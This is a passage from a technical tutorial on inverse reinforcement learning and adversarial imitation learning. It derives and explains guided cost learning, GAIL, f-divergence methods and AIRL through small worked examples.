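This is importance sampling. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the sampler produces some trajectories more often than others. Substituting the estimate into the log-likelihood and differentiating gives

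∇ℓ(θ) ≈ (average of ∇r_θ over the demonstrations) − Σ (wⱼ / Σ wₖ) ∇r_θ(τⱼ).

The update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the samples, especially those with large weights. It requires no planning and no model of the dynamics. The derivation assumes deterministic outcomes. If outcomes are random, the unknown transition probabilities appear in the trajectory probabilities of both the model and the sampler, so they cancel. The result is Ziebart's 2008 formula, which is biased towards risky actions that have a chance of high reward.

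The estimate is correct on average for any sampler that can produce every trajectory, but its variance can be very large. With the commuter's learned weight of −0.83 per toll, the exponentiated rewards of the three routes are 1, 0.434 and 0.188, so Z = 1.62. Suppose the sampler takes the free route only 1% of the time, the one-toll route 9% and the two-toll route 90%. The importance weights are then 100, 4.8 and 0.2. In 50 samples, the free route has a 61% chance of never appearing, and the estimate is then about 0.6. If it appears once, the estimate is about 2.6, so hardly any set of 50 samples gives an estimate near 1.62.

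Long trajectories make this much worse because their probabilities are products over many steps. If a sampler's log-probability for a good trajectory is too low by 0.1 at each of 100 steps, the trajectory will rarely be sampled, and its weight will be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times too large when it is. Unless it is sampled, the update cannot lower its reward, even if that reward is unrealistically high.

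### Training the sampler

The ideal sampler draws trajectories with probability proportional to exp(r_θ(τ)). Every weight then equals Z, so a single sample would give Z exactly. In the commuter example, this sampler takes the free route with probability 0.616, so that route's weight is 1/0.616 = 1.62.

A policy can move towards this ideal through reinforcement learning. For any sampler q,

E_q[r_θ(τ)] + H(q) = log Z − KL(q ‖ p_θ),

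where H(q) is the sampler's entropy, p_θ is the maximum-entropy model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far q is from p_θ and is never negative. The reward function fixes log Z, so a policy that increases its expected reward plus entropy also becomes a better sampler.

Guided cost learning therefore alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy. The robot makes a few attempts with its current policy. The learner uses these and all earlier attempts to update the reward, then improves the policy slightly under the new reward and starts again. If the network has given too much reward to some unexplored movement, the policy tends to find that movement and the next update lowers its reward. Two earlier methods sampled from fixed distributions, one uniform and the other close to the demonstrations.

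The policy learner fits simple linear models of the dynamics around the robot's recent movements and limits how much each update can change the policy. Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Without them, the network can keep raising the reward of the demonstrated movements without changing that estimate, so the likelihood estimate has no upper limit. The density that produced the demonstrations is unknown, so they approximate it with a Gaussian.

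They checked these choices on a simulated point mass with a known distribution of expert trajectories. The full method recovered the average and spread of these trajectories. Without importance weights, it overestimated the spread, and without the entropy term, the learned trajectories had no spread.

### Keeping the reward smooth

A network with thousands of weights can explain 20 demonstrations in many useless ways. Finn and colleagues add two penalties, which in terms of rewards are

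Σ [(r(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ)) − (r(sₜ) − r(sₜ₋₁))]²

and

Σ [max(0, r(sₜ₋₁) − r(sₜ) − 1)]².

The first penalty discourages sudden changes in the slope of the reward along a trajectory, for both demonstrations and samples. The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and discourages steps on which the reward falls by more than 1. It encourages the reward to rise as the expert approaches a goal, so it suits a task like inserting a plug better than one like walking. The first penalty helped in all four settings Finn and colleagues tested, and without it the simulated robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second helped in three of the four.

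### Pegs, plates and almonds

In simulation, Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with the two fixed-sampler methods, which they extended to use neural networks too. The tasks were steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. The learners had 20 demonstrations for each arm task and more for steering, and the reward networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. Results were averaged over four runs from each of four starting conditions. Guided cost learning generally did better on the harder tasks. Giving the other methods more samples usually didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution.

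They then used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, for two tasks that people demonstrated by moving its arm by hand. In the first, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. The researchers' hand-written objective for this task had produced a fast movement that cracked a plate. In the second, the robot had to pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only through its camera. Pouring success is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

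| Task and reward | Fixed uniform sampler | Guided cost learning: policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | – |

Guided cost learning used 90 trial movements to learn the reward for the plate, and the baseline used 100. For pouring with a neural network, guided cost learning used 75 for one cup position and 130 for the other, while the baseline used 150 for each. Finn and colleagues do not state the number of test runs, so the 100% could come from only a few.

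The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters most to anyone who wants the reward itself. The pouring reward was good enough to guide a policy while the learner kept correcting it, but a new policy trained on the final reward often failed. Finn and colleagues explain that the reward is accurate only around the movements the sampler tried. For such tasks, they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward, which achieves imitation but gives up reusing the reward, the reason for learning it. The plate reward did better and also worked for new target positions in the rack.

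Some of the work of choosing inputs also remained. A separate network first reduced the camera images to a few feature points. An attempt to learn the reward directly from pixels failed because too many different rewards fitted the demonstrations.

### A discriminator with a reward inside

Guided cost learning trains a reward to separate demonstrations from a policy's samples, and trains the policy to produce samples that score well. A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014 and best known for generating images, has a similar structure. A generator produces samples, a discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample is real, and each trains against the other. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) prove in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that the two procedures are the same if the discriminator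 is changed in one way.

For a fixed learner, the best possible discriminator is D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + π(τ)), where p is the expert's distribution over trajectories and π(τ) is the probability that the learner's policy produces τ. An ordinary discriminator learns this ratio as a whole. But the learner knows its own policy, so the discriminator only needs to learn the expert's part:

D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)), where f(τ) = r_θ(τ) − log Z.

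Here Z is simply another number to learn. The discriminator maximises the average of log D over the expert's trajectories plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's. The log-odds of D are f − log π, so the derivative of log D is (1 − D)∇f and that of log(1 − D) is −D∇f. The total gradient is therefore

E_expert[∇f] − E_expert[D∇f] − E_learner[D∇f] = E_expert[∇f] − E_mix[2D∇f],

where "mix" draws half its trajectories from the expert and half from the learner. The factor 2D equals exp(f) / (½exp(f) + ½π). This is the importance weight of a trajectory from the mixture, with exp(f) standing in for the expert's unknown density.

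The rest follows by looking at each parameter in turn. For log Z, ∇f is −1, so the gradient is zero when the weights average 1, which happens when Z equals the importance-sampled estimate of the partition function. For θ, ∇f is ∇r_θ, and the gradient is the demonstrations' average minus the weighted average of the samples, exactly as in guided cost learning. The policy, for its part, maximises the average of log D − log(1 − D), which is

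E_π[r_θ(τ)] + H(π) − log Z.

Since the policy cannot change Z, this is again reward plus entropy.

The change to the discriminator keeps the reward from disappearing as the learner improves. Suppose the learner takes the free route on a third of mornings and the commuter takes it on 60%. The best discriminator gives this route D = 0.64. When the learner takes it half the time, D falls to 0.55, and once the two match, D is 0.5 for every route and no longer distinguishes good routes from bad ones. But f = log D − log(1 − D) + log π equals log 0.6 = −0.51 in all three cases. Abbeel and Ng's weights shrank to zero as the learner approached the expert's behavior, whereas f has a fixed target.

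Finn and colleagues prove that the two procedures are exactly equivalent but do not test them experimentally, and the equivalence does not make either one easy to train. The discriminator still has to evaluate whole trajectories, which involves extreme probability ratios. Fu, Luo and Levine later switched to single steps after the trajectory version performed poorly in their tests.

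## Matching occupancy measures and generative adversarial imitation

On the pouring task, guided cost learning produced a good policy but a reward of little use. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why a learner should learn a reward at all if the goal is only to imitate. Finding a reward takes a lot of computation, and the learner still needs reinforcement learning to turn it into actions. They prove that learning a reward and then optimising it amounts to choosing a policy whose visits to states and actions resemble the expert's. The policy can therefore be trained directly to produce similar visits.

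### From policies to visits

Syed and colleagues' linear program already used the occupancy measure, a policy's expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. For a policy π, it is

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. Suppose a taxi driver waits at a rank and at each step either stays or goes home for good, with γ = 0.9. If the driver stays with probability 0.5, the expected visits to the rank, v, satisfy v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × v, so v = 1.82. Staying and leaving each get half of this, 0.91. The remaining 8.18 visits are to the driver's home. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

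The equation for v is one of the linear program's balance equations, also called flow constraints because they account for where the visits to each state come from. When γ is below 1, fixing the action probabilities gives these equations a single solution, so each policy has exactly one occupancy measure. Conversely, dividing ρ(s, a) by the total visits to s recovers π(a | s).

The division fails in a state with no visits. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and act identically in them, but may differ anywhere else. These differences don't affect the return in the original environment, but they can matter a great deal in a game, where another player may change strategy and push the learner into states the experts never entered.

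Occupancy measures are easier to optimise over than policies because the expected return, Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), is linear in ρ, and any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. For example, if one driver always stays at the rank (10 visits to "stay") and another leaves at once (one visit to "leave"), the average of their occupancy measures is 5 visits to "stay" and 0.5 to "leave". This belongs to a policy that stays with probability 0.91. Averaging the drivers' action probabilities would instead give a policy that stays with probability 0.5. This is the policy of the driver in the first example, whose visits are quite different.

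A close match in visits also guarantees a close match in return. Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, each scaled to add up to 1. For rewards between −1 and 1, Bergerault and colleagues bound the loss of return by ε/(1 − γ). The corresponding bound for behavioural cloning is ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the average error in the action probabilities on the expert's states. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the bounds are 1 and 100. The second is larger because cloning's errors compound. However, a learner usually has to interact with the environment to make the error in visits small.

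### Learning a reward, then optimising it

Ho and Ermon allow the reward to be any function of the state and action. With so much freedom, a reward can fit the accidents of a small dataset, so they add a regulariser ψ(r), a convex penalty on the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning then looks for the reward r that maximises

Σ ρ_E r − max over π of [H(π) + Σ ρ_π r] − ψ(r),

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, H(π) is the causal entropy and both sums run over all state-action pairs. The first two terms compare the expert's return with the best return plus entropy that any policy could get. Without ψ, this is the log-likelihood that the maximum-causal-entropy learner maximises. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward that comes out, which gives the soft-optimal policy.

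The penalty only has to be convex in the reward values, not in the weights of a network that computes them. Ho and Ermon note that the smoothness penalties of guided cost learning meet this requirement.

The theorem needs one more idea, the convex conjugate. For a difference x between two occupancy measures, the conjugate of ψ is

ψ*(x) = max over r of [Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) − ψ(r)].

With x = ρ_E − ρ_π, an opponent picks the reward r that maximizes the expert's expected reward minus the learner's, less a penalty ψ(r). Suppose the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards, and the learner takes the commuter's three routes equally often. The commuter's frequencies minus the learner's are 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. The opponent's best reward equals these differences, and ψ* is half the sum of their squares, 0.063. ψ* falls to zero when the learner matches the commuter, so it works as a distance.

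The theorem says that the two-stage procedure returns the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π).

No reward appears in this expression. The learner picks the policy that balances closeness to the expert's occupancy measure against randomness, and the regulariser defines closeness.

### The proof

Write everything in terms of occupancy measures. Causal entropy becomes −Σ ρ(s, a) log[ρ(s, a)/Σ ρ(s, a′)], where the inner sum is over actions a′. Ho and Ermon show that this is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different occupancy measures always has more entropy than the average of their entropies. Now define

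L(ρ, r) = H(ρ) + Σ (ρ − ρ_E) r + ψ(r).

One player chooses the occupancy measure ρ to maximize L, and the other chooses the reward r to minimize it. L is concave in ρ and convex in r.

In the two-stage procedure, the reward player moves first. It chooses the reward r̃ that minimises max_ρ L(ρ, r), which is the inverse reinforcement learning objective with its sign reversed. Reinforcement learning then finds the visits ρ̃ that maximise L(ρ, r̃), since the terms without ρ are constant.

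In direct matching, the visits player moves first. For a fixed ρ, the smallest value of L over all rewards is H(ρ) − ψ*(ρ_E − ρ), by the definition of the conjugate. The visits ρ_A that maximise this value are exactly those in the theorem. We still have to show that ρ_A = ρ̃.

Consider the value of L when the visits come from direct matching and the reward from the two-stage procedure:

min over r of L(ρ_A, r) ≤ L(ρ_A, r̃) ≤ max over ρ of L(ρ, r̃).

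The left end is the best result the visits player can secure by moving first, and the right end is the best the reward player can secure by moving first. The possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set, so by a minimax theorem the two ends are equal for a function of this shape. The middle value must then equal both. The pair (ρ_A, r̃) is therefore a saddle point, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

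So ρ_A and ρ̃ both maximise L(ρ, r̃). A strictly concave function has at most one maximiser, so the two are equal, and equal occupancy measures belong to the same policy.

The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and assumes that a best reward exists, which may not be the case. For example, if the commuter took the free route every morning and there were no penalty on rewards, raising that route's reward would always improve the fit, and no finite reward would reproduce the behaviour exactly.

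### Rewards as prices

Without a regulariser, the matching problem is to maximise H(ρ) subject to ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every state-action pair. L is the Lagrangian of this problem, and each reward r(s, a) is the multiplier, or dual variable, of one constraint. The reward weights in the maximum-entropy model were likewise the multipliers of its feature constraints, but here there is one constraint for each state-action pair instead of one for each feature.

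For the commuter, the multipliers are the logarithms of the route frequencies, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, up to a constant added to all three. Exponentiating and normalising them gives back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Moving a small share of mornings from the two-toll route to the free one lowers the entropy by 1.79 times that share, and 1.79 is the difference between the two routes' rewards. The commuter's apparent preference for a route is thus the entropy given up to match its observed frequency.

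This also explains why the older algorithms are slow. Ho and Ermon describe Ziebart and colleagues' method as dual ascent, which repeatedly fixes the multipliers, solves the rest of the problem, and then adjusts the multipliers. Dual ascent works well when the second step is easy, but here that step is a full reinforcement learning problem.

### What the regulariser decides

Removing the regulariser gives exact matching, which fails on real data. The 128 by 128 grid from Abbeel and Ng's experiments has 65,536 state-action pairs, so a 200-step demonstration leaves more than 99% of them unvisited. Exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting any of these, although the expert may just not have reached them yet. In a random environment, the recorded visit counts may also reflect unusual luck, in which case no policy matches them. A continuous environment would require infinitely many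 constraints.

A regulariser can instead restrict which rewards the opponent may use. Let ψ(r) be zero if r = w·φ for some weights w of length at most 1, and infinite otherwise. The conjugate is then

max over w of w·(μ_E − μ(π)) = ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂,

the distance between feature expectations that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reduces. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, the conjugate is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature, which is the quantity in Syed and Schapire's game. Both methods therefore belong to the same family, with an entropy term added.

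These restricted rewards scale well, and Ho and colleagues had already used them to train large neural-network policies with hundreds of inputs. But the opponent can penalize a difference only if some allowed reward measures it. If the only feature is the number of tolls, the distance is zero for any route frequencies that average 0.5 tolls, whereas matching occupancy measures requires frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

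Ho and Ermon wanted an opponent that could detect any difference but would still be usable with samples. Their adversarial regulariser allows only positive rewards and charges for them on the expert's state-action pairs:

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E [r − log(1 − e^(−r))].

The penalty for a single state-action pair is 4.6 at r = 0.01, falls to a minimum of 1.39 at r = log 2 = 0.69, and rises to 5.0 at r = 5. It therefore discourages both very small and very large rewards on the expert's data. Because the penalty is averaged over that data, it adapts to each dataset, unlike the ball of linear rewards, which is the same for every expert.

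Its conjugate turns out to be a familiar problem. In the definition of ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π), the term Σ ρ_E r cancels, leaving

max over r of Σ [ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − ρ_π r].

Now set D = 1 − e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the expression becomes

max over D of Σ [ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D)].

This is the discriminator's objective from the previous section, applied to single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Choosing the worst reward is the same problem as training the best discriminator. Ho and Ermon's formulas look different because they use costs instead of rewards and define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner.

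The best discriminator is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting it into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant. Ho and Ermon's version of this divergence is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each occupancy measure to the average of the two. It is zero only if the two measures are equal, and it is 0.11 for the learner that uses the three routes equally.

### The training loop

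Generative adversarial imitation learning, usually shortened to GAIL, looks for the saddle point with two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the discriminator. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises log D on the expert's pairs and log(1 − D) on the learner's.
3. Take a reinforcement learning step on the policy with the reward −log(1 − D), plus λ times the causal entropy.

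Suppose that the learner takes each of the commuter's routes one morning in three and the discriminator is as good as possible.

| Route | Expert | Learner | D | Reward −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| One toll | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Two tolls | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The policy should therefore take the free route more often. But if it optimised this reward fully, it would take the free route every morning. The best discriminator would then give that route D = 0.38 and the other two D = 1, which would make the rewards for those two infinite. The learner would swing from one extreme to another, much as the weights in the projection algorithm did. Ho and Ermon avoid this by taking small steps with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in each update. This limit also protects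 the policy from noise in the gradient.

The loop never solves a full reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward and needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon report that the imitator used about as much as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. They suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. Guided cost learning alternates between similar steps and can need fewer trials, but only where simple linear models describe the dynamics well.

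The theory applies less directly to finite data than the formula for D suggests. In a continuous environment, the learner will almost never reproduce one of the expert's recorded pairs exactly. An unconstrained discriminator could memorise the demonstrations, assigning D = 1 to them and D = 0 to everything else, which would give the policy no useful signal to learn from. GAIL therefore depends on a network that gives similar outputs for similar states, so the architecture and the amount of training provide part of the regularisation that the theorem attributes to the regulariser alone.

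### Where the preference goes

When the learner matches the commuter, D is 0.5 and the reward is log 2 = 0.69 for every route, so a new learner trained on this reward alone would have no reason to prefer the free route. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) note in *f-IRL* that the reward from adversarial imitation cannot train a new policy from scratch, so people discard it.

This seems to contradict the duality theorem, in which reinforcement learning on the final reward recovers the policy. The entropy weight λ resolves it. The theorem gives entropy a weight of 1, or some other positive weight, while Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks. Solving for the commuter's saddle point at three values of λ gives:

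| λ | Learner's route frequencies | Rewards at the saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.88, 0.64, 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.56, 0.31, 0.13 | 0.73, 0.67, 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |

With λ = 1, the final reward does carry a preference between the routes, and its soft-optimal policy is the learner's policy, as the theorem states. But the entropy bonus pushes the learner towards using the routes equally, so it no longer matches the commuter. With λ = 0.1, the learner matches the commuter better, but the rewards are closer together. The preference can in principle still be recovered, because dividing the differences between rewards by λ gives roughly the differences between the logarithms of the commuter's frequencies, but a small error in the discriminator could easily hide it.

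At λ = 0, the learner's visits match the expert's exactly, but the preference is gone. The proof fails at its last step, which relied on strict concavity to single out one policy. Under a constant reward, every policy is optimal, not just the expert's. During training, the discriminator keeps the learner's visits close to the expert's by updating when they drift, which a frozen copy cannot do.

The commuter's reward of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 was also a dual optimum, but for a problem with no penalty on rewards and a positive weight on entropy. The optimal reward in the dual therefore depends on the regulariser and λ, and GAIL's usual choice makes it constant. When an episode can end early, even a constant reward can favour some policies over others, and this affects the benchmark results.

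### Other ways to measure the mismatch

The Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to a large family. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between distributions P and Q is

D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q f(P/Q).

Training a discriminator works for the whole family because a convex function can be written as a maximum over straight lines, f(u) = max over t of [tu − f*(t)], with f* again the convex conjugate. Applying this to every term gives

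D_f(P ‖ Q) = max over T of {E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)]},

where T is any function of the samples. Both averages can come from samples alone. The best T is f′(P/Q), as *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) sets out, so a trained T measures the ratio of the two densities. A restricted network in place of T gives a lower bound on the divergence.

Ho and Ermon's appendix already builds regularisers from a broad class of classification losses. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) give the general formula in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. Written in terms of rewards, the regulariser is ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E [f*(−r) + r], and its conjugate equals the f-divergence D_f(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E).

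The choice of f matters most when the learner cannot match the expert exactly. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), is infinite if the learner does anything that the expert never does. The forward divergence, KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π), is infinite if the learner never does something that the expert does. A learner that always takes the free route has a reverse divergence of 0.51 from the commuter, but an infinite forward divergence. Minimizing the reverse divergence therefore tends to produce a learner that reliably does part of what the expert does, while minimizing the forward divergence tends to produce one that covers everything the expert does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite in both cases.

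Behavioural cloning fits the same scheme. It minimises the forward divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Unlike GAIL, it uses a divergence that puts more weight on covering everything the expert does, and it does not try to match the expert's states. To find out which difference explains why adversarial methods do better with few demonstrations, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which aims to minimise the forward divergence over states and actions together, and compared it with the other methods on simulated robots. They concluded that matching the states contributes most.

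FAIRL is a less clean test than its derivation suggests. Let ℓ = log D − log(1 − D), which for the best discriminator is the logarithm of ρ_E/ρ_π. For the learner that uses the commuter's routes equally, the rewards are:

| Divergence | Reward | No tolls, one toll, two tolls |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | ℓ | 0.59, −0.11, −1.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 1.03, 0.64, 0.26 |
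| Forward Kullback–Leibler (FAIRL) | −ℓe^ℓ | −1.06, 0.09, 0.36 |

FAIRL's three rewards average −0.20, which is the negative of the forward divergence, as Ghasemipour and colleagues prove. But each reward depends on the learner's current frequencies. A policy step that treats the rewards as fixed sends the learner to the two-toll route, which the learner already takes too often. The conclusion about states may well be right, since the adversarial methods share that feature, but FAIRL's performance doesn't isolate the effect of the forward divergence.

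Ghasemipour and colleagues also say that the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues minimizes the reverse divergence. Ni and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the method approximates a forward divergence between whole trajectories, using importance weights that may be biased.

### Demonstrations without actions

A video of someone walking shows where the legs go, but not the torques at the joints. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapt GAIL to such recordings by letting the reward depend on the state and the next state. The learner then matches how often the expert makes each transition,

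ρ_π(s, s′) = Σₐ ρ_π(s, a) T(s′ | s, a),

and the discriminator compares pairs of successive states.

Torabi and colleagues prove a duality result for this case too, leaving out the entropy term to simplify the analysis. The result is weaker than the original because different policies can produce the same transitions. For example, if two buttons open the same door, we cannot tell from the recording which one the expert pressed. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner matches the expert's transitions, but not necessarily the expert's policy. This is usually enough for imitation, since the aim is to have the same effect on the environment.

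Dropping the next state as well as the action loses more information. An agent that runs clockwise round a track visits every position as often as one that runs anticlockwise, so a learner that matches only states may run the wrong way. Torabi and colleagues raise this objection for cyclic tasks in general. Bergerault and colleagues use a similar idea to construct a worst case, a game with three states and two cooperating players. The expert pair and another pair visit the three states equally often, but the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step and the others lose 1, because the rewards depend on the actions. Matching only states is safe when the reward depends only on the state.

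That is the case Ni and colleagues address with f-IRL, and they keep a usable reward. Their learner has a network r_θ(s) and trains a soft-optimal policy for it. It then changes the network to reduce the f-divergence between the expert's state visits and that policy's. They derive the exact gradient. For the forward divergence, it equals, up to a positive factor,

−Cov(Σ ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ), Σ ∇r_θ(sₜ)),

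where ρ_θ gives the policy's state visits, both sums run along a trajectory and the covariance is taken over the policy's own trajectories. Moving against this gradient raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the policy visits too rarely.

This method also uses a discriminator, but only to estimate the ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ. The reward is a separate network. When the two sets of visits match, the ratio reaches 1 and the gradient vanishes, so the reward stops changing but does not flatten. The method needs the inner loop that Ho and Ermon had removed, because the gradient assumes that the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward. Ni and colleagues also show that a person can specify the desired visits without giving any demonstration, for example as a bell curve around a goal.

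### Matching visits and the Bellman equation

Another way to recover a reward from occupancy matching is to learn a Q-function and solve the Bellman equation for the reward, so that r(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. This works only if the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for the expert's reward at every state-action pair. The difference between the two sides of the equation is called the Bellman error.

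Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, show that occupancy matching does not guarantee this. They measure the error in the learner's Q-values against the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the expert's next action. For a given start, the average error over the expert's visits equals the expert's average reward minus the learner's. Matching the two average rewards therefore makes the average error zero, but individual errors can remain and cancel out. If the error is +2 in one state and −2 in another that the expert visits equally often, the average is zero, but a reward computed from the Q-values is wrong by 2 in both states.

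Matching the whole occupancy measure exactly would leave less room for this, because the learner would then act like the expert in every visited state, and its Q-function for a given reward would have no error there. But a learner with finite data matches only approximately, and large errors of opposite sign can still average out to a small difference.

A small Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values either. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant C to the true values produces an error of only (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.99, values that are too high by 10 everywhere have a Bellman error of 0.1. The constant does not change the ranking of actions, so a learner can imitate well with values that are far off.

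## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: separating reward from dynamics

Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory discriminator proposed by Finn, Christiano and colleagues, but it overfitted the demonstrations and gave the policy a poor training signal. They kept the reward inside the discriminator but scored single steps instead of whole trajectories, as GAIL had done, and called the result adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The simplest form of AIRL imitates well but learns a reward that is useless in a different environment, a problem the rest of the method is designed to fix.

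### One step at a time

The discriminator looks at one state and one action:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here f is the function to be learned and π is the learner's current policy. Training works as it did for whole trajectories, except that the policy now gets a reward at each step, equal to log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The policy therefore still maximises reward plus entropy, with f as the reward.

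Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best discriminator gives ½ to every pair. This requires exp(f(s, a)) to equal π(a | s), which by then is the expert's policy π_E. So the optimum is

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

A soft-optimal expert chooses action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The learned function, log π_E(a | s), is therefore the expert's soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

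Before that point, the target for f still shifts somewhat with the learner's policy. The best discriminator has log-odds of log(ρ_E/ρ_π), and adding log π gives f = log π_E(a | s) plus the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visits to s to the learner's. The trajectory version doesn't have this extra term. Accordingly, Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator follows the maximum-likelihood gradient only when the policy is already optimal for the current f, and the policy usually lags behind f during training.

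### Copying by another route

The advantage fits the demonstrations perfectly as a reward, but the logarithm of any policy fits that policy equally well. Rawat and Rust give log π(a | s) as an example of a trivial estimate that fits all observed behaviour but differs from the true reward.

The soft Bellman equations show why the advantage, log π_E(a | s), fails as a reward when the dynamics change. If r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) and every state has value 0, then Q(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), and V(s) = log Σ_a π_E(a | s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. Since all states have the same value, an agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead. This is true whatever the dynamics are, so an agent that trains on the advantage in a new environment will act exactly as the expert did in the old one, just as a perfect clone would.

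Suppose an agent can go through a left door to room X, where it collects a reward of 1, or through a right door to room Y, where it collects nothing. The episode then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left door has a soft Q-value of 0.9 and the right door 0, so the soft-optimal expert reaches X with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1) = 0.71. The advantages are log 0.71 = −0.34 for the left door and log 0.29 = −1.24 for the right.

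Now a builder swaps the doors, so that the left one leads to Y.

| Reward used to train the new policy | Reaches X, original doors | Reaches X, swapped doors |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| State-only reward: 1 in X, 0 elsewhere | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The advantage still favours the left door because the reward for going left includes the value of what used to be behind it. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. They define a reward as disentangled with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of those dynamics.

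### A reward and a potential

Restricting f to the state alone would not work. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the discriminator has to represent the advantage, which differs between actions even if the true reward does not. Fu and colleagues instead let the discriminator see the next state as well, and build f from two functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

This is a state-only reward g with potential-based shaping added. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the expert's advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. The discriminator can then fit the advantage with g = r and h = V, so only h depends on the dynamics.

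In the two-room example, V is 1 in X, 0 in Y, and log(e^0.9 + 1) = 1.24 at the start. The left door gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.24 = −0.34 and the right door gets 0 + 0 − 1.24 = −1.24, as before. But the preference for the left door now comes from h, and g contains only the reward for being in X.

Training follows GAIL's loop, except that the discriminator also takes the next state as input and learns g and h together. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D) instead of GAIL's −log(1 − D). Any reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the policy.

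After training, the designer keeps g and uses it to train a new policy wherever one is needed. Fu and colleagues warn that the final reward can be hard to optimise from scratch, because the network no longer scores earlier policies as it did when they were current. They reduce the problem by also training the discriminator on the learner's transitions from the previous 20 rounds.

The method also allows a reward g(s, a) that depends on the action. This is the better choice for plain imitation. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored about half as much with a state-only reward. But an action-dependent g can represent the whole advantage, with h equal to zero, so the decomposition no longer separates the reward from the dynamics.

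### When the split is unique

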